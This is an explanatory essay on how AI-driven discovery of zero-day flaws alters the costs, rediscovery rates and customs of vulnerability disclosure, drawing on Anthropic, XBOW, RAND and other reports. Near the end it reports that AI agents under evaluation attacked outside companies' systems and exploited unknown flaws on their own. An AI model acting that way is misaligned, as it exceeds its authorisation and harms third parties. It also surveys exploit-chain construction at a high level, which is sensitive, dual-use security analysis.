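# How AI discovery of zero-day vulnerabilities changes the economics of disclosure

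## Zero-days, disclosure and the parties involved

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling others about a security flaw in software, usually first the people who can repair it and later everyone who runs it. Its customs took shape between the late 1980s and the mid-2010s, when few people could find serious flaws. In 2026, AI systems began reporting flaws by the thousand. That April, the AI company Anthropic announced a defensive programme in *Project Glasswing* (2026). According to the announcement, an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to open-source projects and knew of 629 that the projects had patched, according to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

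Disclosure is an exchange between researchers and software projects, and its terms were based on the scarcity of researchers' insight. Valsorda (2026), a former head of security for the Go programming language, describes the exchange from a project's perspective in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. A researcher gives a project rare insight and keeps quiet while the project prepares a fix, and the project answers quickly and gives credit. Valsorda thinks the insight and the silence have both lost most of their value because maintainers and attackers can now run the same models.

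### From a bug to an exploit chain

Suppose an invented software library, Larkspur, displays photos inside messaging apps. One of its programmers miscalculates how much memory a caption needs, so the app crashes whenever someone opens a photo with a very long one. This mistake in the code is a bug. Most bugs are not security problems, but this one is also a vulnerability, because a stranger can send a photo that makes the phone run the stranger's commands. This fits the definition in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a manual from CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated flaw reports since 1988. Under that definition, a vulnerability lets someone violate a security policy, even one that nobody has stated.

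Telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug takes judgement. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) describes many of the AI-assisted reports sent to curl, the data-transfer tool he leads, as polished, technically correct and wrong about security. Such a report is a candidate until a competent reviewer reproduces the problem and confirms that it is a vulnerability, which makes it a validated finding. Candidates can far outnumber validated findings. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

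An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability. In this example, it is a photo file that takes over the messaging app when the recipient opens it. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that an input that crashes a program may be of no further use to an attacker, and that an exploit that works every time on a test machine may still fail against a hardened target.

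Larkspur's exploit is limited in this way because the phone confines each app to a sandbox, a walled-off area, so the attacker gets only the app's messages. To reach the rest of the phone, the attacker needs a second vulnerability, in the operating system, to escape the sandbox. Using the two in sequence makes an exploit chain. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built a real exploit chain without human help, linking several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel to get from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

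The remaining two terms, zero-day and n-day, depend on who knows about the flaw. The Larkspur flaw is a zero-day as long as nobody who could fix it knows about it. It becomes an n-day once it is public or has a patch, and it remains one on every phone whose owner has not updated. Usage varies for the period in between, when the maintainers know about the flaw but have released nothing. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) also uses "0-day" for attacks on flaws that the vendor had long known about. Some counts of zero-days follow that usage and include any flaw that was attacked before a patch existed.

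### The life of one flaw

Invented dates for Larkspur show how the intervals fit together.

| Date | Event | Who knows | Who is in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | A programmer introduces the flaw | Nobody | Nobody yet |
| June 2023 | A researcher finds it and sells an exploit to a broker | Seller, broker, the broker's customer | The customer's targets |
| 3 February 2026 | A second researcher finds it and reports it privately | Also the second researcher and the maintainers | The same targets; everyone, if the report leaks |
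| 20 March 2026 | The maintainers put a fix into the public source code | Also anyone who reads the change closely | All users, who have no update to install |
| 1 April 2026 | The maintainers release the update and an advisory | Everyone | All users who have not updated |
| 15 May 2026 | One particular user installs the update | Everyone | The users who still have not |

The flaw's code lifetime, from introduction to fix, is seven years. Its secret lifetime, from the first private discovery to publication, is a little under three years. The embargo, during which the second researcher and the maintainers keep the report private, lasts 57 days. The patch gap for the user in the last row is 56 days, the first twelve of which the user could not have avoided, however diligent.

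Schneier (2001), in his security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, plotted the danger from a vulnerability over time and called the area under the curve the window of exposure. The danger is slight while nobody knows about the flaw, rises as word spreads, and jumps by orders of magnitude when somebody turns the flaw into a tool that unskilled people can run. A patch reduces the danger, but never to zero, because many machines go without it. Later measurements by Bilge and Dumitraş support the jump. They studied 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure and found that the volume of attacks grew by up to five orders of magnitude afterwards. Disclosure therefore shifts the risk from a few chosen targets, who had carried nearly all of it, to whoever is slow to update.

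Real flaws seldom have dates as complete as Larkspur's. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) searched open records for the history of vulnerabilities that attackers had used. They found the disclosure date for almost all of them, but they never found the day the vendor received or acknowledged a report. Such records also don't show when a flaw was introduced or when users installed the fix. Even the recorded start of exploitation is often just the day a catalogue listed the flaw.

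### The parties and their interests

The finder first decides whether to report the flaw, publish it, sell it or keep it secret. Reporting brings credit and sometimes a bounty, which a vendor may pay directly or through a bounty platform, a firm that runs reward programmes for others. The platform needs vendors willing to pay and finders whose reports are worth paying for, so a flood of worthless reports harms its business with both groups.

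The maintainer gets a chance to repair the flaw before attackers learn of it, but has to spend time on the report. Stenberg says assessing a report takes hours to days, and the fix is usually quick once he has confirmed the problem. Open-source maintainers often do this work unpaid, on evenings and weekends. A vendor, meaning a company that sells a product containing Larkspur, can budget for the work but has a reputation to lose, and keeping the flaw secret lets it avoid both embarrassment and a rushed fix. Users suffer the break-ins, and updating can also cause them considerable disruption. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration that press reports connected to hasty patching.

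Exploit brokers buy working exploits and resell them, mostly to governments, and these exploits lose their value once a fix is published. Governments have competing interests, since intelligence agencies and police use secret flaws while other departments run the software that contains them. Criminals depend least on zero-days. They take the cheapest route that works, as Pesoli and colleagues stress, and can often get in with stolen passwords, phishing or an old flaw on an unpatched server.

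AI laboratories are the newest party to disclosure. They find flaws in other people's software on a scale no research team has matched, and they sell the models that find them. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* says the company published a reporting policy partly because its systems had already uncovered zero-days in third-party software. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher generally confirms each finding before the company reports it. The company labels the report as AI-discovered and tries to agree on a pace of reporting with any project for which it has many findings. Laboratories gain publicity from every impressive flaw they find. Schneier complained in 2001 about security firms that published vulnerabilities to promote their own products, but conceded that a selfish motive does not make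 the information bad.

### What makes a flaw valuable

A flaw is valuable to an attacker as long as it stays open on the machines the attacker wants to reach. Secrecy keeps it open, because maintainers who learn of a flaw will probably fix it. Every use of an exploit risks detection, which is a reason to use a good one sparingly. Pesoli and colleagues model the price of a flaw as a function of its usefulness to the buyer, its scarcity, its exclusivity, the legal risk and the available substitutes. Publication ends the exclusivity immediately and removes the usefulness gradually, as users update.

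A defender gains almost nothing from just knowing about a flaw. If Larkspur's maintainers know of the flaw but have not written a fix, their users are as exposed as before. A released fix that nobody installs may even leave users worse off, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. Code Red, Nimda and other computer worms of 2001 spread through flaws that vendors had already patched, in some cases a year earlier. Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, admitted in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) that few people had applied the patches.

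Cheap discovery therefore does not by itself favour defenders or attackers. If a second finder reports Larkspur's flaw, that starts the process that ruins the broker's investment, but if the finder keeps quiet, the broker loses some exclusivity and users gain nothing.

### From full disclosure to deadlines

In the early years of computer networks, people reported flaws privately to the vendor. After 1988 they could report them to CERT, which verified the flaws, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix was ready. Schneier recalls that vendors had no reason to hurry, because CERT published nothing before then. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened the researchers who found them.

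Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, did the opposite and let members post full details for anyone to read. *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Rauch, 1999), written by a founder of the website that maintained the list, defended this practice by noting that attackers had often held an exploit for months before an honest finder told the vendor. Other exploits had surfaced between the report and the patch, either through leaks or because someone else had found the same flaw. The case for full disclosure thus rested largely on a belief about how often different people find the same flaw.

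The quarrel peaked in the autumn of 2001. Culp called the practice "information anarchy" and noted that all of that year's big worms had used published instructions, sometimes copying even the file names. He argued that an administrator doesn't need to know how a flaw works to patch it, just as a person doesn't need to know how to cause a headache to take an aspirin. Schneier answered that vendors had begun to fix flaws promptly only because publication shamed them. There was evidence for both positions. Publication had helped attackers reach users who were slow to patch, while secrecy during the CERT years had let vendors leave flaws unfixed. The two men also disagreed less than it seemed. Schneier wanted vendors to have a few weeks' warning and thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use exploits. CERT by then gave vendors 45 days, and Microsoft was proposing 30.

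Agreement on a common rule took longer. According to SecurityFocus' *The Realities of Disclosure*, Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal proposed a formal standard in February 2002 and got a lukewarm response. In July 2010 Google complained that vendors were invoking "responsible disclosure" to delay fixes, sometimes for years, while attackers rediscovered the flaws. It suggested a limit of 60 days for fixing a critical flaw in widely deployed software, after which its researchers might publish even without a fix. That same month, Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) replaced the loaded word "responsible" with "coordinated", and the new name lasted. Google moved to a 90-day deadline in 2015, and Anthropic used the same deadline in 2026.

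Deadlines do seem to have made vendors patch faster. According to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*, the Zero Day Initiative, a bounty programme then owned by HP, found in nine years of its own data that vendors had learned to patch faster, and cut its deadline to 120 days; Microsoft objected that faster is not always better. The programme was defending its own policy, but it also had more cases to count than most. Meanwhile, as Rich Mogull observed in *Research Revisited* (2014), whole companies were making their living by selling bugs to governments and other bidders, and many flaws were never disclosed at all.

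### Four quantities

Whether this settlement survives cheap discovery depends first on the cost of a validated finding, including failed runs and checking. A candidate finding costs far less, but that figure is a poor measure of the cost of discovery.

The second quantity is the rediscovery rate, the share of privately known flaws that someone else finds within a stated period. If the chance that another person finds and reports a given flaw is a steady 5 per cent a year, the flaw stays secret for twenty years on average. At 50 per cent, it stays secret for two, which makes both a broker's stock of flaws and a long embargo much less sensible. Valsorda's case against embargoes assumes a high rate. An episode from October 2026 is consistent with that assumption. The security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a serious flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and another firm,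 Wiz, independently found and reported both that flaw and a second one (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*). OpenAI nonetheless responded to the PHP case with a plan that still relies on secrecy, in which selected organisations learn of a critical flaw before the public does. One case is not enough to show whether Valsorda or OpenAI is right about the rate.

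Rediscovery depends in turn on how many flaws there are to find. If two searchers each find 100 flaws at random in a pool of 1,000, they should expect about ten in common, but in a pool of 100,000 they will probably have none. Some real flaws are easier to find than others, and people who run the same model will overlap more than chance predicts. Whether fixing flaws makes software safer also depends on the size of the pool. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla used vulnerability records from around 2002 to study whether the rate of discovery in a program falls as people find and fix its flaws. He could not rule out that the rate stays constant, in which case disclosure may not reduce the cost of intrusions at all.

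Finally, remediation capacity is the number of flaws that people can check and fix in a given time, including releasing and installing the fixes. The slowest of these steps limits it. Human review before each report goes out already limits how many flaws Anthropic can report, and maintainers start their work only when a report arrives. When discovery exceeds remediation capacity, the queue of known, unfixed flaws grows, and each flaw has to stay secret until it is fixed.

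## What it costs AI to find a flaw and to build an exploit

Published prices for flaws and exploits produced with AI run from about $4 to $40,000, mostly because some are for candidate flaws and others are for validated findings, working exploits or reliable exploit chains. A government that wants to read one person's phone needs a chain reliable enough to run on that phone's exact software version without causing a crash that someone could investigate. The cost of a chain includes the cost of every earlier stage and every failed attempt.

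### The accounting

Pesoli and colleagues set out the cost of a validated finding as an equation:

cost per finding = (generation + validation) / (candidates × share confirmed)

The cost of generating candidate vulnerabilities is the model's bill, which depends on how often it runs and how much text it reads and writes, plus the cost of the machines on which it builds and tests the software. The cost of validation is the number of candidates multiplied by the hours needed to check each one and the checker's hourly cost. The cost per vulnerability is the sum of these two costs divided by the number of confirmed vulnerabilities, so money spent on false alarms raises it. To calculate the cost per exploit, Pesoli and colleagues add the cost of working out what an attacker could do with each finding, then divide the total by the number of exploitable findings.

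A hypothetical search shows which of these terms matters most. Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate flaws at $20 of computing each, and an expert who costs $100 an hour spends two hours checking each one. The search costs $220,000 regardless of how many candidates are real. The last column shows the cost per finding if each check took 15 minutes.

| Share confirmed | Findings | Cost per finding, two-hour checks | Cost per finding, 15-minute checks |
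|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 940 | $234 | $48 |
| 20% | 200 | $1,100 | $225 |
| 5% | 50 | $4,400 | $900 |

When each check takes two hours, checking accounts for $200 of the $220 spent per candidate. Free computing would lower the cost of a finding only from $234 to $213 in the top row and from $1,100 to $1,000 in the middle row. A cheaper model therefore helps much less than faster checks or a higher share of candidates confirmed.

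The share of reported flaws that are confirmed varies widely in real searches. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what language models can do in vulnerability research, lists shares from about 5 per cent for the reports curl received in 2025 to 97 per cent at wolfSSL, an encryption library. Independent firms confirmed 90.6 per cent of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they assessed. In October 2026, a published set-up running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that anyone can download, had 94.5 per cent of its findings confirmed on a company's production code.

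The share of reports that are confirmed also depends on how much filtering came before the count. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has another copy of the model read each report and discard those that are wrong or trivial. Professional reviewers then check the most severe ones. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports, which suggests that its ranking is a good guide to what they should read first.

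Some checks need almost no human time. Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. A tool called a sanitizer detects these errors as they happen, so it can confirm a candidate flaw automatically. The team found no false positives when it used this tool in its search of the video library FFmpeg. The team also reports that all 112 bugs the makers of Firefox received from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, were real.

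Pesoli and colleagues count 22 of the same 112 reports, or 19.6 per cent, as vulnerabilities. This is compatible with the other count, because a sanitizer can prove that a bug exists, but somebody still has to judge whether it matters for security. If that judgement takes between half an hour and two hours per report, at $100 to $250 an hour, Pesoli and colleagues calculate that it adds $255 to $2,545 to the cost of each Firefox vulnerability. Logic flaws, where the code runs as written but permits something its author never intended, are even harder to confirm because they cause no error that a tool can detect.

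### Anthropic's tests of April 2026

Anthropic gave copies of Mythos Preview a program and its source code on a machine without internet access, and used a short prompt to ask them to find a vulnerability. Each copy focused on a different file. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious had been in the code for 27 years and let a stranger crash a machine over the network. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

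Pesoli and colleagues estimate that the OpenBSD campaign cost at most $417 to $833 per reported finding, before human checking. They divide $20,000 by 24 to 48 findings, which is how they interpret "several dozen". Some commentators called the result a "$20,000 bug", but that is too high because the campaign found many. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, which is too low an estimate because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

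In one internal Anthropic test, AI models found flaws much more often than they built exploits. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash from one (mildest) to five (full control of the program). The model caused 595 crashes at grades one and two and a handful at grades three and four, and it took full control ten times. About one run in twelve caused a crash, and about one in 700 gave the model full control. Opus 4.6 never got above grade three.

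The gap between the models was even wider when they started from flaws already found. In several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. Pesoli and colleagues put the older model's cost at about $2,000 per exploit, based on a total bill of $4,000. Even if running the experiment with Mythos Preview cost ten times as much, each of its exploits would cost about $220. But the older model's exploits were crude and worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's defences, so neither figure is the cost of breaking into a Firefox user's computer.

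Other tests kept the defences on. Starting from a Linux flaw that others had already found and patched, the model wrote an exploit that gave an ordinary user complete control. This took half a day and cost less than $1,000. On FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, the model turned a single request into a working remote attack on a 17-year-old flaw in several hours, without help. Opus 4.6 had needed guidance from an outside firm to exploit the same flaw.

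In several thousand scans of Linux, the model found flaws that a stranger could trigger over a network, but the system's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of them remotely. It also found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not build a working exploit for it. For web browsers, it built the first stages of exploits alone, and researchers then worked with it to make the results more serious. In one case, they produced a web page that could write to the core of the operating system.

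### One flaw and successive models

In *The falling cost of a hack*, the security company Xint reports testing seven generally available models on a critical zero-day in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The flaw had not been in their training data. The best model of eight months earlier had run for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. A model found it in July for $43, and another found it in September in 13 minutes for $4.24.

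Because the flaw was the same in each test, the fall in price is easy to see. The price fell tenfold in about two months, and by more than that since the failed run, which set only a lower limit on what the older model would have needed. The $4.24 figure itself is less informative, because it covers only a successful search of the right program. Xint, which sells vulnerability scanning, tested a single flaw that it already knew was there. Pesoli and colleagues warn against treating such replays as discovery, since the cost of a real search also includes looking in all the places where there is nothing to find.

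### A Chrome chain in six days

Chrome is among the hardest targets in common use, because code from a web page runs inside two sandboxes, one within the other. In August 2026, the security firm XBOW broke out of both. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes a chain of three previously unknown flaws: one in V8, one in the code that displays animated images, and one in the program that handles Chrome's crashes. Once a user opened a web page, the page could run a program on their computer. Google paid $250,000, its first full-chain reward under rules it had introduced in April.

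XBOW used agents (copies of a model that plan and carry out long tasks) running OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, and the charges came to roughly $40,000. The firm ran parallel searches with narrow goals, such as escaping one particular sandbox, rather than asking one agent for a finished exploit. The agents read source code, tested ideas and wrote the exploit's stages. The researchers chose the targets, supplied context, challenged results, redirected searches and decided which parts to join. They also kept spare parts ready. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that Google turned out to know about one of the flaws already, so XBOW used a spare to replace that stage.

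Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four needed six to nine months to build such a chain. But XBOW had prepared for the six days of work in August. It had set itself the challenge in January, and its first Chrome chain took two months. The August work therefore shows how long it takes a team that has recently built one chain to build another.

### The first criminal case

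By spring 2026, criminals also had a zero-day exploit that they had apparently developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, describes a group that was planning mass break-ins. Their exploit got past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers. Google alerted the vendor, which issued a patch.

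Google had "high confidence" that an AI model, though probably not its own Gemini, had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The script had textbook formatting, plenty of explanatory notes and an invented severity score. These traits are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that one found the flaw. The type of flaw is also consistent with discovery by a model. The tool's developer had written an unjustified exception into the login check, and language models are better at detecting such contradictions than testing tools that look for crashes.

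The exploit was of limited use on its own because an attacker still needed a valid user name and password. Google believes that finding it early may have prevented its use, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that mistakes in the criminals' implementation probably hindered them. But attackers who already hold stolen passwords may need only a way past the second login check to run a mass campaign. Google Threat Intelligence Group also found attackers cycling through accounts and free trials to use premium models, so they may pay less for AI than legitimate customers do.

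### Are zero-days now cheap?

Finding a flaw is now cheap in code that a model can both read and run. Anthropic's campaigns cost hundreds of dollars per finding, and a few thousand is a reasonable upper estimate once an expert has checked the result. A reliable exploit chain against a hardened target is not as cheap, although it costs far less than it did. Sceptics have reasons to doubt even these claims.

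Companies choose which successes to publish. If a laboratory searched twenty programs and wrote about the best three, its costs would look lower than they were. The survey by Lbath and colleagues partly addresses this problem. It credits a system with a skill only if most of the system's results hold up, and it gives independent confirmation more weight than a developer's own account. By that standard, several systems from different developers find and confirm vulnerabilities without human help, and about nine in ten of their reports are right. Anthropic's results are therefore not just a product of one company's selection. But the share of reports that are confirmed doesn't measure how many searches found nothing or how many flaws the models missed.

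A related complaint is that Mythos Preview did little better than cheaper models on most standard security tests. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* accepts that GPT-5.5, a public model, performed about as well on most of them, but argues that they measure general hacking skills, such as breaking into networks, and not the discovery and exploitation of zero-days. This defends the findings, but the complaint still has some force. If public models are close behind on related skills, cheap discovery and exploitation will not stay confined to Anthropic's chosen partners for long. Lbath and colleagues estimate that downloadable models trail closed ones by about eight months on security benchmarks.

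A more serious problem is that many of the quoted prices leave out failed runs. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, had GPT-5.2 attack a hardened build of QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. The successful run on the hardest version cost about $50, but Heelan was running four agents in parallel and puts the true cost nearer $150. For OpenBSD, the whole campaign cost 400 times as much as the successful run. Still, the campaign total of $20,000 includes the failures and covers several dozen findings, and it is a small sum for a software company or a criminal group. Cheap runs also make a low success rate tolerable. If only one run in a hundred like Xint's succeeded, the flaw would cost $424.

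Nearly all the published figures leave out expert labour, and including it changes the comparison for the XBOW chain. Four people working for six to nine months put in roughly 3,800 to 5,800 hours. At the $100 to $250 an hour that Pesoli and colleagues use for checking, the old method cost about $400,000 to $1.4 million. According to The Hacker News, Dolan-Gavitt built the August chain alone with the agents. Six twelve-hour days at the same rates would add $7,000 to $18,000 to the $40,000 model bill. If XBOW's first chain took four people the full two months, their time would have cost $128,000 to $320,000, several times the later model bill. On these assumptions, labour cost more than the model for a team's first chain but less for its next.

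Models also need less guidance than they did. In *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit*, the security firm Hacktron describes a week of sessions in which its researcher Mohan Pedhapati guided Opus 4.6 through an attack on an outdated version of V8. The target was the chat app Discord, whose built-in copy of Chrome was nine major versions behind. The model charges came to $2,283, according to *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* (Paganini, 2026). A full working week at $100 an hour would have cost $4,000. Three months later, Pedhapati reported in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* that a newer model had written an exploit for the page-handling part of a recent Chrome with only limited guidance. At Anthropic, engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview for a remote exploit in the evening and had a working one by the next morning.

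The best reason for doubt is still the gap between finding a bug and building a reliable exploit chain. XBOW's demonstration opened the calculator on a test version of Chrome. A spy agency would need an attack that works every time, undetected, on whatever version the target has installed, and brokers pay millions for that reliability and for exclusivity. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model XBOW used, identified bugs and the building blocks of exploits in Chrome's and Firefox's code but did not produce a full chain on its own. XBOW's researchers chose the parts and joined them together.

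That distance is getting shorter in at least two ways. Carlini and colleagues argue that many defences work by making exploitation tedious, and that these will weaken because a model can complete tedious steps quickly. Defences that put up a hard barrier should keep more of their value. Some agents have also carried out whole attacks without anyone directing them. Lbath and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI attacked outside companies' systems and, over days to weeks, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in them. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and was one of the victims, and the evaluation group METR both confirmed the attacks.

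## How long a flaw stays secret and how often it is found again

When searching for flaws costs less, more people do it, so a secret flaw is more likely to be found by someone else. Studies from before AI tools were common measured this risk and got very different results, but they counted different events in different kinds of flaw. In one private collection of exploits, outsiders found and published about 6 per cent of the flaws in a year. In the Android phone system, 22 per cent of serious flaws were independently reported a second time.

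### Age, secrecy and time under attack

A flaw's age does not reliably predict how long it will stay secret once somebody finds it. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, had been in the code for years when Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently in 2014, within days of each other. It was therefore probably known but secret for only a short time, unless somebody had found it earlier and kept quiet. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) uses Heartbleed as its opening example of rediscovery.

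People searching for flaws in 2026 are finding many older than that. Lbath and colleagues found that people reported 6 to 11 times as many severe flaws at least ten years old per month in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Most of the increase matched the general rise in published flaws, but the share of old flaws among those of known age also grew by 6 to 9 percentage points. The comparison covers most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3 per cent of flaws in other software, because the age of the rest is unknown. It also cannot show whether attackers were using any of the old flaws before they were reported.

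Some of this hidden use comes to light later. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) measured how long attackers had been using flaws before publication. They identified malicious files that exploited published flaws in Windows and its programs. Then they searched records that the antivirus company Symantec had collected from 11 million computers for the earliest download of each file. A download before the flaw was published meant that attackers had had a zero-day. They found 18 such flaws published between 2008 and 2011, including 11 that had not previously been known as zero-days.

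The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaws became public, and the longest lasted 30 months. Attacks using 15 of the 18 flaws reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, which helps explain why nobody noticed. The average is a lower bound because the download records began only in February 2008, and some attacks may have started earlier. It also leaves out the time between finding a flaw and first using it, so the flaws' secret lifetimes were even longer. The method could detect only flaws that eventually became public, so it would miss any that attackers used throughout those years and kept secret.

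### A private collection of exploits

Measuring directly how long flaws stay secret requires dates from people who keep them secret. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, obtained such dates from a group that finds flaws and writes exploits in private. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) calls the group Busby and describes 207 of its flaws from 2002 to 2016, in products from 64 vendors. Of these flaws, 55 were in Microsoft products and 39 in Linux. The group had bought only 4 per cent of the flaws from others, and it built more than 70 per cent of its exploits within a month.

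About half the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so their full lifetimes were unknown. Leaving them out would have made lifetimes look too short, so Ablon used Kaplan-Meier analysis, which counts each of these flaws as secret for as long as the researchers could follow it. By this method, flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

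Ablon also estimated how often outsiders found the same flaws. The researchers divided the 14 years into equal intervals. At the end of each one, they counted the flaws that others had found and published, removed them from Busby's stock, and carried the rest into the next interval with Busby's new finds. The collision rate, which is the median share of the stock lost per interval, was 5.7 per cent for intervals of a year, 2.8 per cent for half a year and 0.87 per cent for 90 days. Over the whole 14 years, Busby lost 40 per cent of its flaws this way. Ablon warns that anyone can make the risk look large or small by choosing the interval.

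Ablon tested whether a flaw's lifetime depended on the type of flaw, the vendor, whether the source code was public or the type of exploit, and found no statistically significant effect, probably because the sample was too small. Herr and colleagues point out that the sample was smaller than it looks, because accurate dates existed for only 61 per cent of the flaws, which leaves about 127, or nine a year. RAND has also kept the data secret, so nobody else can check the result.

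### Second reports to vendors

Vendors sometimes receive a second report of a flaw while they are still fixing it, and these duplicates give another measure of rediscovery. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, used them to answer Rescorla, who had assumed that two people would rarely find the same flaw. Ozment searched Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 for flaws credited to more than one finder. To rule out teamwork, he checked the finders' own published reports or wrote to them. Of 182 flaws with a named finder, 14 (7.7 per cent) had at least two independent finders.

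The gaps between reports varied widely. For one flaw, the second report came nine days after the first. For another, the first finder wrote to Microsoft around April 2002 and the next in August 2004, two months before Microsoft released the patch. During the 28 months between those reports, anyone else who found the flaw could have attacked every user of the product.

Herr and colleagues did a similar count on a larger scale. They included high- and critical-severity flaws in Chrome, Firefox and Android, plus medium-severity flaws in OpenSSL, and counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it.

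| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported at least twice | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures replace higher ones. The first version of the paper, from July 2017, put rediscovery at 15 to 20 per cent a year, and at up to 23 per cent for Android, as the security news site Naked Security reported. Reviewers then questioned the Chrome data. Google's automatic testing system, ClusterFuzz, had filed some of the duplicates, and in other cases one person had reported the same flaw twice. Herr and colleagues checked the Chrome duplicates by hand, filtered the Firefox ones again, and published corrected rates that October, which were about three percentage points lower for each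 browser.

Most second reports came quickly. In Chrome, 6.9 per cent of the flaws were reported again within a month and 9.5 per cent within three months. In Android, the figures were 13.9 and 20.2 per cent. About a fifth of the rediscovered flaws in Chrome, and nearly a third of those in Firefox and Android, had three or more finders, and one flaw had twelve.

### Why the rates differ

After three months, outsiders had found less than 1 per cent of Busby's flaws but 20 per cent of Android's. Herr and colleagues call the gap striking and disagree with RAND's low figure, though they accept that RAND was asking a different question.

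Part of the gap comes from differences in the flaws themselves. Busby collected flaws to use in attacks, so it had reason to prefer ones that others would miss. Many people who report to vendors find whatever is easiest, and others are more likely to find those flaws too. Figures that Herr and colleagues obtained from Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, fit this explanation. Finders there rediscovered 16.9 per cent of the most severe flaws, but 28.1 and 25.8 per cent of those in the next two grades. Heavily tested software may also have fewer easy flaws left. In 2015, researchers and HackerOne, another bounty platform, presented a simulation that put rediscovery at 9 per cent in immature software and below 1 per cent in hardened code.

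The vendors' figures are also hard to read as annual rates, because people have little reason to report a flaw again once a fix is out. If Chrome's flaws had stayed open and people had gone on finding them at the first month's pace, second finders would have reached 58 per cent of them within a year. The recorded figure was about 10 per cent. It was lower because fixes cut the count short, and probably also because the easy flaws were found first, but the data don't show how much each effect contributed. When someone keeps a flaw from the vendor, no fix is coming to cut short the time in which others can find it.

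Researchers also have to decide when two finders have found the same flaw. Two people may describe different symptoms of one mistake, or a vendor may merge two related mistakes into one entry, as Ozment suspected of Microsoft. Herr and colleagues were strict about what they counted as a duplicate in Chrome. For instance, they excluded a second report if nobody could reproduce it, and they admit that they may have rejected some real duplicates. They did count a flaw that ClusterFuzz and an outsider had both found, even if both had used the same kind of tool. They reasoned that attackers can run widely available tools too, so the overlap is still a real danger.

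Finally, many rediscoveries are never recorded. OpenSSL's low rate is partly due to poor record-keeping. Its list of duplicates omits the most famous rediscovery, Heartbleed, because the project credits only Mehta. Attackers have even less reason to announce a flaw they find, so counts of public reports miss the ones they keep secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry about other spies finding flaws and keeping quiet, whereas RAND measured how often flaws became public.

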